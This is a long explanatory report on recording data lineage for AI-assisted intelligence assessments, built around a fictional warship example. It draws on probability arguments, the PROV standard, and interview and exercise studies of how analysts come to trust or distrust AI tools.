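The majority calculation is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows.

Copies do more harm than the table suggests, because they always agree. When three independent reports agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time, and when they split two to one, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who mistakes three copies for independent reports will always be 93 per cent sure but right only 70 per cent of the time. A lineage record cannot make the copies more accurate, but it can show the analyst that they are copies and that 70 per cent is the right figure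 to use.

An agency might instead ask more analysts, or more AI models, to read the same material. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as the jury grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and goes no higher. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't make the evidence any less misleading.

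Suppose the four items on the warship would lead an ideal reader to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and a language model reaches the same conclusion as that reader 80 per cent of the time. One model is then right 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the models' reading errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 66 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 70 per cent as more models are added. Combining models therefore helps by removing reading errors, but the agency needs another source to get beyond 70 per cent.

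The models' reading errors may not be independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Two language models trained on much the same text could share a misreading for the same reason.

Letting AI models discuss the evidence has the same limit. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves that when models repeatedly revise their answers in response to each other's, without outside input, they cannot gain information about the evidence from one round to the next. They lose some if each round merges the answers by voting or summarising in a way that discards relevant detail. Only a new input with direct access to the evidence can add information, which for the warship might mean a second satellite pass.

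The inequality assumes that the assessment comes from Y alone, but a language model also draws on what it learned in training. If W stands for that knowledge, the limit becomes I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W), which can be higher. For example, a model might have learned that this navy often cancels leave for inspections, and it would then be right to give the press reports less weight. But the lineage of W is usually unknown. The model may have learned this from a naval manual or from an old article on one of the same two news sites. If it came from the article, the analyst would again be counting a source twice, and the record would not show it.

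### Why summaries can still help

The data processing inequality is about ideal readers with unlimited time and skill, so it doesn't imply that analysts should always read the raw reporting. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that an ideal classifier choosing between two categories can never gain from having its data processed first, but they also show that a realistic classifier can.

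Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that assigns each new item to whichever of two categories has the nearer average. It estimates both averages from labelled examples, and those estimates are noisy when each item has thousands of measurements. Turgeman and Tirer remove measurements that don't help separate the categories, and prove that this improves accuracy for any finite number of examples. The processing makes the existing information easier to use without adding any. Similarly, a ship classifier that learned from a few hundred pictures might do better on images after another program has removed the haze.

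Tran and Kiela make a similar allowance for language models, which can overlook relevant material in a long or noisy input. An analyst with thousands of messages and twenty minutes to read them can also miss relevant material, and will probably do better with a good summary. The original reporting is still worth keeping, because a summary written to answer one question may leave out details needed to answer another.

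*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tests how much information can be lost when several AI models each see part of the evidence and pass on only a probability. In a machine-monitoring task, the models' private readings were independent once the machine's state and the shared evidence were fixed. For two of the models, combining the probabilities gave exactly the right answer in all 32 possible patterns of readings. In a compatibility task, combining the probabilities led to only 44 correct answers out of 60, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the loss came from passing on probabilities instead of details.

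Something similar could happen with the warship. Suppose that, according to the intercept, the ship at berth 4 will sail, and the image shows which ship is at berth 4. Neither item alone is strong evidence about whether this warship will sail, so a program that converted each into a probability might report 50 per cent twice. The two items together settle the question, but an analyst can discover this only if the lineage record leads back to the items themselves.

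### Lineage as a graph

To find a shared source automatically, software needs the lineage in a form it can search. The PROV standard edited by Moreau and Missier represents it as a graph, in which labelled links connect entities, activities and agents. Part of the warship's graph, in a simplified version of PROV's own notation, looks like this:

```
used(translating, intercept)
wasGeneratedBy(englishText, translating)
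wasAssociatedWith(translating, translationProgram)
wasDerivedFrom(englishText, intercept)
wasDerivedFrom(articleA, post)
wasDerivedFrom(articleB, post)
```

The first four lines cover the translation of the intercept and the program responsible for it. Software can use the last two to trace both articles back to the same post. PROV can also bundle a set of such statements and record who made them and when. That record matters if, for example, the company that sells the translation program also wrote the log of its performance.

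PROV describes what happened, but an analyst also wants to know how people judged the quality of each item. Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, built a system for intelligence analysis that adds these judgments. In an appraisal, a person or program judges an item, activity or agent and gives a confidence or likelihood on ICD 203's scales. An evidence link records that someone thinks one item counts for or against another. When people disagree about an item, the system keeps each view. It can also record that someone prefers one item to another, or that a set of items fit together or conflict.

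In their fictional example, an analyst wants to know what supports the system's conclusion that a cargo vessel, the *Lady Ada*, was in the United States. The graph shows three routes to that conclusion: the vessel's own position signals, a shipping news article and a Twitter post. For every item, the software works out which combinations of earlier items would be enough to support it. The analyst can then withdraw a source, a program or a whole class of data and see which conclusions are no longer supported.

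If the analyst withdraws everything the ship reported about itself, the position signals no longer support the conclusion, but the article and the post still do. If the analyst also withdraws named entity recognition, software that picks out the names of ships and places in text, the conclusion has no support left. The article and the post came from different sources, but both depended on the same kind of program. Only the transformation record shows that these two lines of support could fail together, because a list of sources would show all three as separate.

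In the warship case, withdrawing the dockworker's post would remove both articles and leave the image and the intercept. Withdrawing the translation program would remove the intercept too, and the assessment would rest on one image that no person had looked at.

The system can also pass confidence values through the graph. In the *Lady Ada* example, a human gives one document a confidence of 0.1, which lowers the confidence in everything that depends on it. When a point has several inputs, the user chooses whether it takes their minimum, maximum or average confidence. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) applies the same ideas to planning but fixes the rule for combining inputs. A step that needs all its inputs is as reliable as the weakest one, and a conclusion with alternative supports is as reliable as the strongest one.

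These rules are simple enough to follow on a screen, but their results differ from the arithmetic above. The weakest-input rule gives five necessary steps at 95 per cent each a score of 95 per cent, although the chance that all five are right is about 77 per cent. The strongest-support rule gives 50 per cent to two independent press reports that would each justify 50 per cent, although together they justify 80 per cent. It is correct for two copies of one post. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated Bayesian methods could raise the score for diverse corroboration. Until someone adds them, the colours and scores are better for finding weak points than for setting the probability in a finished assessment.

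A source may also continue to influence analysts after it is removed from the graph. Heuer describes experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. They kept their impressions of their own ability even after the experimenters explained the deception. Friedman and colleagues had not yet run a user study, so their example shows what the software can do, but not whether it helps analysts reason better.

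### What a complete record leaves open

Friedman and colleagues assume that every program logs its work correctly, completely and at the right level of detail. They warn that if one doesn't, the confidence scores and withdrawals become unusable or, worse, misleading. Even if the assumption holds, a complete record can describe false data, such as a dockworker's rumour.

Deliberate deception is worse, because it can defeat the search for shared sources. Suppose the enemy navy wants observers to think that the ship is leaving. It moves a fuel barge alongside, broadcasts a false message and tells the crew that their leave is cancelled. The image, the intercept and the dockworker's post would have separate lineages, so the graph would show three independent lines of evidence. It would omit their common cause, a decision at the navy's headquarters, because that decision was made before any of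 the records began. A shared ancestor in the graph is good evidence that two reports are not independent, but reports without one may still have a common cause.

The record also gives only weak evidence of what caused the AI system's answer. PROV does not count an unused input as a source of the result, but it deliberately leaves open how to determine which inputs had an influence. A citation doesn't settle this, since it shows at most that the model had the intercept and linked it to the sentence. Researchers have measured a separate problem, in which citations don't support the text at all.

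Withdrawing an item in Friedman and colleagues' system doesn't show whether the item affected the model's judgement either, because the software recalculates the recorded graph without running the language model again. A more direct test is to remove the intercept from the model's input and have the model write a new assessment, preferably several times, since its wording and conclusions can vary between runs. If the judgement changes consistently, the intercept had an effect.

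This test can miss an influence when the evidence is redundant. If an analyst removes one of the two press articles, the model can still get the story from the other, so neither article will seem to matter. The analyst would have to remove both at once, and the lineage record shows that they belong together.

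## What analysts say they need to know: interviews and design studies

A full lineage record for the warship assessment could have hundreds of entries, and an analyst with twenty minutes would read only a few. One way to choose those few is to ask analysts, as several research groups have done, usually while designing software for intelligence work. Most groups recruited between four and sixteen analysts and often spent an hour or less with each. Their findings are therefore more useful for learning what kinds of information analysts want than for estimating how many want it.

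### Links back to the source

Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten military analysts while designing SmartBook, a system that drafts situation reports from the news. The analysts had between one and ten years' experience writing intelligence reports, and seven rarely used language models. SmartBook groups articles about a crisis into major events, generates strategic questions about each event and has a language model answer them in short summaries with citations.

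Eight of the ten analysts judged AI by much the same standards as a human colleague. They wanted dependable information, transparent reasoning and a basis in facts they could verify. The ten disagreed about how much control they needed. Four wanted a say in everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative, while six were content to review a draft as they would a junior colleague's. The four would probably want to see the sources before the software starts writing, but a record attached to the finished draft might be enough for the other six.

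The same analysts then took part in design sessions. They walked through a storyboard of how someone writes a situation report and tried each step on sample situations, with help from search engines and ChatGPT. They asked for traceable data sources so they could check the credibility of automated output, and they wanted to understand the system's logic. In the finished system, an analyst can go from a sentence in a summary to the claim behind it, then to the passage in the news article and to details about the publisher.

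When the ten analysts tried this version, they first checked thoroughly whether its sources were authentic and whether its summaries represented the context correctly. They checked less as they got used to SmartBook. Eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. Three felt no need for further research before trusting it, while another three felt they needed more. Two said their trust depended on how much harm a mistake could cause.

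People check a new colleague's work less as they come to trust them, but doing the same with SmartBook is sensible only if its citations are good. Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested the citations with an automated checker, which may itself make mistakes. Although 97 per cent of sentences had a citation, the cited passages fully supported only 69.2 per cent of sentences, and 64.7 per cent of the citations were relevant. An analyst who stopped opening the links would see a citation on nearly every sentence but couldn't tell which sentences lacked full support.

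A senior analyst at a US defence and security firm also edited 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards, adding a great deal and deleting very little. The analyst judged more than half of the faulty summaries incomplete and found inaccurate information in 18.6 per cent of them. The analyst could spot what was missing because the researchers supplied the passages the language model had worked from.

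The "possibly" missing from the warship assessment is an omission of this kind, and an analyst could find it by opening the news article. The filter had already dropped the repair notice, so no link leads to it.

Gangi Reddy and colleagues recruited the ten analysts through their own networks, because confidentiality agreements made it hard to find others. They warn that analysts outside military intelligence may have different needs. SmartBook uses only news articles, so nobody in the study judged an intercept or a satellite image.

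Two later studies support the request for links. *SummShaper* (Harrison, Evans and colleagues, 2024) gave five analysts a series of AI summaries with links from each sentence to the source document. Their written comments ranged from 11 to 769 words. One analyst really liked having the links but found they made the summary harder to read. Another pointed out that when a sentence has several sources, it isn't clear which source supports which part. A reader of the warship assessment would have the same difficulty with a single sentence that cited the image, the intercept and both articles, as some might.

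The researchers planted two false statements in each of three summaries. They report that analysts noticed the false statements in many instances but give no detection rate. No group read the summaries without links, so the study can't show whether the links helped.

In *VisPile* (2025), six professional analysts from US intelligence agencies each spent an hour with a tool that combines a language model and a knowledge graph, which maps how people, places and things are connected. All six had serious concerns about trusting and understanding the tool, and the researchers concluded that traceability was vital. But the analysts mainly tried features that saved them from reading. One noted how many of these the tool had and was keen to use them. Wanting traceability is compatible with wanting to read less, since an analyst may want to skip most documents and still be able to open the one that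 matters.

### What a search leaves out

For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021) asked six experienced analysts in UK Defence Intelligence to describe a memorable task from start to finish. The analysts worked on subjects including cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and each analyst checked a diagram of how the researchers had understood their account.

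Four of the six analysts described recording their judgements and caveats with an audit trail back to the source reporting. One explained that somebody might return a month or three years later and ask, "why did you say that?" So these analysts keep lineage records partly to defend their work later, which is different from deciding whether to trust something today. A record could be useful for that defence even if nobody opened it the day the report came out.

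The interviews covered the analysts' own past work, not AI output, and the researchers themselves drew the lessons for software. For example, they recommend that a system for predicting social unrest display the caveats, its sources and any missing information that could improve the prediction.

In a preprint of the same study, Hepenstal and colleagues raise a problem that a better record might not fix. Analysts learn what is normal by reading large numbers of reports. If software reads the reports and extracts the names and places for them, analysts may lose the background knowledge that lets them notice when something is missing. For example, an analyst who has read only AI summaries, rather than years of harbour reports, may not think to ask why there is no news about the warship's faulty engine.

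*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) compared analysts who had information about a system's processing with analysts who didn't. The ten analysts came from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service, and each had at least three years' experience in a role involving network analysis. They investigated the sale of an illegal firearm by putting questions to Pan, a system that searches for links between people, phones, vehicles and organisations. They had to work out who owned the phone that had sent the message "I'll buy the gun."

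All ten analysts could see a graph of the data behind each answer. Five could also read descriptions of each search's purpose and limits. For example, when an analyst asked how two people were connected, Pan searched for a chain of no more than three links, so it would return nothing if the shortest chain had four.

One analyst who had the descriptions at first assumed that if Pan found no path, no path existed. After reading them, the analyst said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right," and later suggested splitting a search into two questions to find more links. An analyst without the descriptions assumed that a search for "connections" would return every indirect link, and so discounted a key suspect.

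The numbers point the same way, but there aren't many of them:

| Measure | Group with descriptions of the searches | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements about how Pan worked | More | 0.042 |
| Mistaken statements about how Pan worked | Fewer | 0.005 |
| Pauses of over three minutes between questions | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Correct statements about the case | No significant difference | 0.485 |
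| Mistaken statements about the case | No significant difference | 0.364 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the descriptions had no effect. With five tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.01. The results for mistakes about Pan and for long pauses would meet that threshold, but the result for correct statements about Pan would not. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the descriptions helped analysts understand the tool, and weaker evidence that they led to better conclusions. Because of the pandemic, the analysts didn't operate Pan themselves, but told a researcher over a video call what to ask it.

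These findings apply directly to the warship. Suppose the filter searched only for the ship's name, but the repair notice used its hull number. The filter would miss the notice, and a record of the four items it kept would still look complete. An analyst who also knew the search terms could see the gap and run another search.

Similarly, one analyst in the SummShaper study wanted software that retrieves parts of a document before summarising it to give some insight into which parts it had retrieved and why.

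A busy analyst couldn't inspect every search this closely. Hepenstal and colleagues designed Pan after interviewing four experienced analysts, who each described one investigation. From these accounts, the researchers inferred 658 specific questions that the analysts had tried to answer, about 165 per investigation. The analysts had wanted each answer as quickly as possible. A short warning that a search stops at three links would probably help them more than a full log of how it ran.

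### Colleagues and report formats

Analysts also get context from each other. For *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (2023), Block, Bookner and colleagues interviewed 16 people at a summer research programme in 2022. The interviewees had between six months and 26 years of experience as analysts, and included specialists in signals, languages, cyber threats and satellite imagery. Each interview took about an hour, and the researchers took notes rather than recording it.

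The analysts described finished reports that "die" in a database because the people who need them never receive a notification or miss it. A follow-up phone call often solves the problem. Analysts know who is interested in a subject, so they call those people and sometimes walk them through a new report.

Block and colleagues call their findings preliminary, some of the points they describe may come from a single interview, and they didn't ask about AI or lineage. But the phone calls suggest that a lineage record for AI output should name a person who can answer questions. If a linguist had translated the intercept, an analyst could call the linguist and ask whether the verb might mean "ready to sail". When a program does the translation, the analyst needs to know which linguist, if any, is responsible for checking it.

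A tool that records lineage also has to fit the way an agency already works. CISpaces, which has built-in provenance recording, helps analysts weigh competing explanations of conflicting or incomplete information. Intelligence analysts evaluated it for *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023). Professional analysts from British, American and international agencies supported the research, and the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded it.

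Toniolo and colleagues, who developed CISpaces, conclude that it could help people focus on the more credible interpretations of the evidence. The drawbacks they report came mostly from its mismatch with organisations' existing standards for input and output formats, not from its technology.

This problem could keep a lineage record from reaching the reader. The endnotes in a standard US report have no field for details such as a classifier's version. If an analyst has to paste a conclusion from a tool like CISpaces into such a report, the processing steps will probably stay in the tool.

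### Data lineage or details of the model?

The evidence doesn't support the view that analysts care mainly about where the data came from and can leave the model to engineers.

*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), for which CETaS consulted stakeholders, examines what analysts need from machine learning. According to UKAuthority, a British news site on public-sector technology, CETaS recommended tailoring explanations to the reader, since analysts, data scientists and oversight bodies need different ones. It also found that technical work on explaining machine learning tends to focus on mathematics. CETaS suggested involving analysts in prototyping and testing models, and offering them data science as a support service.

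UKAuthority's article quotes the lead author, Anna Knack, as saying that one challenge is presenting the right amount of technical information about a model's performance, so that users keep an appropriate level of trust. Her concern is how well the model works, and the article doesn't rank data lineage against details of the model, so it doesn't support the idea that analysts care more about the data.

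The SmartBook analysts asked to be able to trace sources and understand the system's logic. Hepenstal and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of the need for both, because every analyst could already see the data behind each answer. Seeing the data was enough for simple searches, but for more complex ones, the analysts who had only the data misunderstood what Pan had done.

Studies of people who aren't intelligence analysts have had mixed results. *From keywords to semantics* (2025) asked people who search for datasets what they thought of using language models to find them. They wanted to know where a model looks for data, whether the sources are reliable, how confident the model is in its answers, and who is responsible for it, as well as its version number, release date and limitations.

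*Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) describes a study of people who analyse material such as interview transcripts. Most of them judged a language model by whether its results seemed meaningful and useful. Only those who knew the limits of language models valued detailed accounts of a model's reasoning, and they still preferred to look at the data directly.

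Some of the disagreement may arise because "details of the model" covers several things. A model's account of its own reasoning is often less useful than the original document. A version number is little use to an analyst who has no performance figures for that version. But a statement of what the software searched for and where it stopped can change what an analyst does next, as it did for the analyst who split one search into two.

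### What analysts ask for, in order

The list below is ordered by strength of evidence, starting with the items that have the most direct support from intelligence analysts. Items near the bottom may still be important.

1. A way back to the raw item. The SmartBook analysts asked for traceable sources, and an analyst in Harrison and colleagues' study welcomed the links. *VisPile* calls traceability vital. Four of the six analysts whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed kept an audit trail for their own work.
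2. The original source and its credibility. The SmartBook analysts checked whether sources were authentic before they trusted the summaries, and the people searching for datasets wanted reliable sources too.
3. The processing steps and their limits. The SmartBook analysts wanted to understand the system's logic, and one of Harrison and colleagues' analysts wanted to see what the software had retrieved and why. In Hepenstal and colleagues' experiment, every analyst who lacked this information misunderstood some of Pan's searches.
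4. Caveats and gaps. Hepenstal and colleagues' interviewees recorded caveats in their own work. The recommendation that AI systems should list missing information comes from the researchers.
5. A person to ask. Block and colleagues found that analysts explain reports to each other by phone, but nobody in the study asked for a contact name on AI output.
6. Known error rates. Knack's comment about model performance supports this indirectly. Gangi Reddy and colleagues also planned to build trust through consistent, validated performance, but they don't report that analysts asked for error rates.
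7. The model's version. The only direct request comes from the people searching for datasets in *From keywords to semantics*.
8. The date and the collection method. None of these studies reports a specific request for either.

The last entry is surprising because an old satellite picture could easily mislead an analyst about the warship. Perhaps analysts don't ask for dates because they expect them, and US endnotes already require them. The absence of collection methods probably has more to do with the studies, since people who test software on news articles have no reason to ask which satellite took a picture or which receiver picked up a message.

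The first entry also needs care, because linking to the two news articles would meet a request for traceable sources, even though neither article leads to the dockworker's post.

The samples are too small to turn this list into percentages. Even if the ten SmartBook analysts had been a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true figure between about 44 and 97 per cent of all analysts. None of the samples was random. Block and colleagues recruited people at a data science laboratory and its summer programme, who may be more interested in new tools than most analysts.

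What analysts want may also change as they gain experience with language models. Most of the SmartBook analysts rarely used the models, and among people who analyse interviews, only those familiar with the models' limits wanted to see detailed reasoning. Analysts who have been misled by a few fluent summaries may ask for different things than first-time users do.

### Do analysts use what they ask for?

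People often ask for more information than they use, and several of these studies show signs of this. The SmartBook analysts checked sources less as they grew familiar with the system. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents a tool that compares each claim in an AI answer with evidence from scientific papers. The 26 researchers who tried it valued the checks in principle and trusted the AI's answers less, but they edited its text much as they did when it came with ordinary citations. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated interface hindered their use of the checks.

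Readers further from the analysis may want even less. Two decision-makers with experience on Canadian government boards also tried SmartBook. They thought data lineage was important, but less so than getting information on time and in a suitable format. Two people are very weak evidence, but their view fits the example of the commander who wants an answer about the warship in twenty minutes.

This is a good reason not to show every reader everything, but a weaker reason not to keep the record, because one person may need it long after another has ignored it. The analyst who expected questions three years later, for example, would have little use for an audit trail on most days. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* similarly reports that people who used a language model rarely examined the evidence behind a result, while those who received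 their work would accept results only if someone could justify and verify them.

One analyst in Harrison and colleagues' study suggested hiding the sources until a reader clicks on a sentence. This would make the summary easier to read, and designers could learn from the clicks which kinds of sentence analysts want to check. It would work less well for problems that a reader has no reason to suspect. If the sentence about cancelled leave already seemed to have two sources, nobody would click on it to ask whether the two articles shared one. In the warship example, the software would need to display a warning about the shared source without waiting for a click.

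## Trust gained and lost: recalled incidents and a tabletop exercise

Analysts often ask for more information than they later use, so studies of what they say they need may not show how they decide whether to trust an AI tool. Two research projects come closer to showing this. In one, researchers asked intelligence professionals to recall events that had changed their trust in a tool. In the other, CETaS gave senior British officials fictional AI output and observed how they made decisions with it.

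### Incidents that people remembered

Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, describe early results from interviews with people who had worked in US naval intelligence. They used the critical incident technique, which collects detailed accounts of past events. Each participant named an AI tool they had worked with and described one or more events that made them gain or lose trust in it. The researchers noted which of about a dozen factors appeared in each account.

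The first nine stories included four about gaining trust and five about losing it.

| Factor | Gained trust (4 stories) | Lost trust (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the tool does, how and why | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation among colleagues | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

In two of the five stories about losing trust in a tool, the person cited no errors. But nine stories are too few to rank the factors, and a factor's presence in a story doesn't prove that it changed anyone's mind. The first row also has the highest count partly because its category is very broad.

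*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) is the full study and covers intelligence work more widely. It analyses 30 incidents recalled by 29 people in various US military and intelligence organisations. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in whether people gained or lost trust in AI, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

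Two later publications reuse these incidents. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, examines the influence of other people in the same 30 incidents. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, combine material from the earlier work with 30 cases from a public database of AI failures and eight new interviews, four of them with people in national security. Because their evidence overlaps, the four publications are not four independent studies.

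### Bad data and known faults

In one of the naval stories, search and rescue planners used a geospatial tool and, according to the participant, "put garbage in and got garbage out". The planners didn't understand the theory behind the tool, so they couldn't find the errors. A list of the inputs might not have helped them much, because they would also have needed to know which values mattered and what a plausible one looked like.

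By contrast, a signals intelligence collector kept using a tool that made mistakes, because the collector understood its strengths and weaknesses. The tool was good at noticing signals a person might have missed but bad at identifying them. The collector used it as a tipper, which alerts an analyst to something worth examining, and didn't rely on its classifications. This trust, which came from knowing the technique, was close to calibrated.

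Another participant in the same project gained confidence in a tool because it "consistently gives results that are imperfect". People can allow for a consistent fault once they know about it.

But a good technique couldn't make up for missing data. One participant described models for predicting political and military developments as the best ever made, but said "they just won't ever have enough data" in real operations. The programme was cancelled. In one of Dorton and Stanley's new interviews, a user lost trust in a dashboard that left out important variables because nobody had good data on them. The user worried that analysts would be impressed by the display and never ask what was missing.

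Some of the complaints were about lineage. An intelligence user lost trust in a search tool that mixed primary and secondary sources without distinguishing them. In another account, possibly from the same person, a user abandoned a search tool partly because it returned a junior analyst's evaluation of a report when the user wanted the original. Users of a different system protested when a new version removed the raw data from the display, because they had been comparing that data with the AI's output to spot things the AI had missed. The developers eventually put the data back.

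People who lose trust in a tool don't always stop using it. One intelligence team began checking every line of data before running its system, which took a lot of work. Another routinely checked one input parameter to make sure the system was working correctly. A lineage record might reduce this checking, but only if the team trusted the record.

In the most alarming story, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off the coast of Virginia reported a dangerous aerial threat. The officer in charge of tactical decisions nearly sent the crew to battle stations, but then realised that the threat couldn't be in that area. The sailor didn't know that the software was set to automatically give each contact the most dangerous identity it couldn't rule out.

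Such a setting may be sensible when missing a real attack would be disastrous. But the label then means "we cannot exclude this", which a reader could easily take to mean "this is probably what it is". To avoid the mistake, the sailor needed one sentence about how the program chose its labels. A transformation record that gave only the program's name and version wouldn't have been enough.

The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the whole section. They regained it by making correct calls and answering questions, which took nearly half the deployment.

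### Other people's influence

Researchers usually treat trust in AI as a relationship between one person and one tool. Dorton found 27 cases in the 30 incidents where other people's dealings with a tool affected a user's trust in it:

- whether users or subject experts had helped to develop it (10 cases)
- who had labelled, selected or entered its data (7)
- whether people who weren't using it confirmed its results (4)
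- whether colleagues still had the skill to notice its mistakes (2)
- how colleagues used its results (2)
- whether technical help was available (1)
- whether users could send feedback to the developers (1).

The seven cases about data are the most relevant to lineage. One participant said that the people labelling a system's training data were too inexperienced. The labellers couldn't answer "I don't know" or record how confident they were. In another case, a participant trusted a system more because a person was verifying the data that went into it.

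US rules already require analysts to document where an AI tool's training data came from. An entry naming only the agency that supplied the data might meet that requirement while leaving out the fact that the labellers had been guessing. This omission resembles the missing "possibly" in the warship assessment, but it would affect every picture the classifier labelled.

Dorton cautions that bad labelling may affect trust simply because analysts take it as a sign that a tool will perform badly, in which case these cases don't require a new theory of trust. Either way, knowing who prepared the data helps an analyst judge the output.

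Confirmation by other people is harder to interpret. One participant gained trust in a tool after another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat was in the area. Dorton counts people as confirming a result if they reached their conclusions without the AI. But they might have used the same data as the AI, and their agreement would then make the AI look more reliable than it was.

Colleagues can also damage trust in a tool that works as intended. Expert users told Dorton and Harper about newcomers who passed quick AI estimates to their superiors as fact. The experts took a month or longer to find the actual answer, and when it differed, the newcomers had to tell their superiors they had been wrong. To prevent this, a "quick estimate" label would need to stay attached to the figure as it moved up the chain of command.

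These interviews miss errors that nobody noticed. An analyst who never found out that a classifier had misled them would have no incident to report, and might still trust the classifier. Participants also chose their own incidents, and they already knew how each one had ended when they explained why their trust had changed. Dorton and Stanley make no claim about how common any of the problems are.

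The tools are also old by current standards. Dorton and Harper published the full study before modern chatbots were in wide use, and Dorton and Stanley define AI broadly enough to include rule-based systems. One network management system had been in use since the 1980s. A signals collector can learn how a classifier behaves over several years, which is much harder with a language model that its developer replaces every few months. One participant who had been away from a tool assumed, without evidence, that its developers had fixed its earlier failures. This incident makes a better case for recording the model's version than the interviews about stated needs did.

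### Officials and an election

CETaS carried out its study between June 2023 and January 2024 for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers and senior officials. Thirty people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials, took part in interviews and focus groups. The study also included a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government discussed how they would respond to a fictional threat to an election. They received assessments supposedly based on a machine learning classifier, which was invented but technically plausible.

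The officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning they couldn't interpret, and they asked for corroboration that they could interpret. Only a minority asked how the developers had trained the model, how well it had done in tests or how people had used it before.

The others may also have thought such details were important. Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, and those with less knowledge were left out of parts of it. One admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that they lacked the confidence to decide. People who don't know what training data are can't easily ask where they came from. Officials at every level of expertise wanted strong assurance about the model's performance and integrity.

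The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. In the warship case, they might order another satellite pass if the AI labelled a ship as refuelling, but be much warier of a claim that it was refuelling because the navy planned an attack.

Asking for corroboration is sensible, but officials would still need the lineage of both findings to know whether they were independent. For example, a human-written report might agree with the classifier that a foreign state runs certain social media accounts only because its author relied on the same list the developers used to train the classifier.

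CETaS warns that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They might have asked more searching questions than in a real meeting, or kept quiet to avoid revealing ignorance. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same findings without being told about AI, so it can't show how much of the scrutiny was due to the AI label. Its results apply to senior decision-makers, who read finished assessments, not to the analysts who write them.

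CETaS expects officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI. That would be reasonable if they had seen the systems perform well, but familiarity alone is a poor reason to ask for less.

### From error rates to one rating

Ministers and senior officials don't have time to read a model's test results. CETaS therefore proposes that analysts simplify the technical information in stages, a process it calls dimensionality reduction. The analyst starts with measures such as error rates and details of the model's origins and training data, reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then combines those into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps the analyst choose the wording for likelihood and confidence in the finished assessment.

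The first reduction loses the most information about lineage, because accuracy and consistency don't show where the training data came from, who labelled them or whether they resemble the case at hand. A classifier trained and tested on pictures of one navy's ships could score well on both measures and still misidentify another navy's.

Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose an agency tests two classifiers on the same 1,000 harbour pictures, 100 of which show a ship refuelling.

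| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling ships found, out of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 10 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a "refuelling" label is right | 86% | 68% |
| Chance that an unlabelled ship is refuelling | 4.3% | 0.6% |

Classifiers A and B have the same accuracy, but an analyst should use them differently. A "refuelling" label is stronger evidence when it comes from A, while the absence of one is more reassuring when it comes from B.

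In one of Dorton and Harper's incidents, some intelligence users gained trust in a tool with poor accuracy and many false alarms because it found real threats in more data than they could ever have read themselves. The tool's low accuracy score would not have reflected this benefit.

The second reduction, to a single rating, loses the difference between consistent and erratic errors. A program that always predicts a ship's departure a day too early might get the same middling rating as one that is usually right but sometimes wrong by a month. An analyst could correct the first program's predictions by adding a day, but only if they knew about the error.

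The last stage can put some of this information back. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes how British analysts express doubt. They choose a standard term for likelihood, such as "likely" for roughly 55 to 75 per cent, and give a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. This rating reflects the information used, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They then briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and what effect it has. For the warship, an analyst could write that the judgement depends partly on an automatic label that no person has checked.

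Better arithmetic would still leave some gaps, because the measures in this scheme describe the model rather than the particular assessment. A model could be rated excellent even if its assessment relied on two articles from the same post and a filter had dropped a repair notice.

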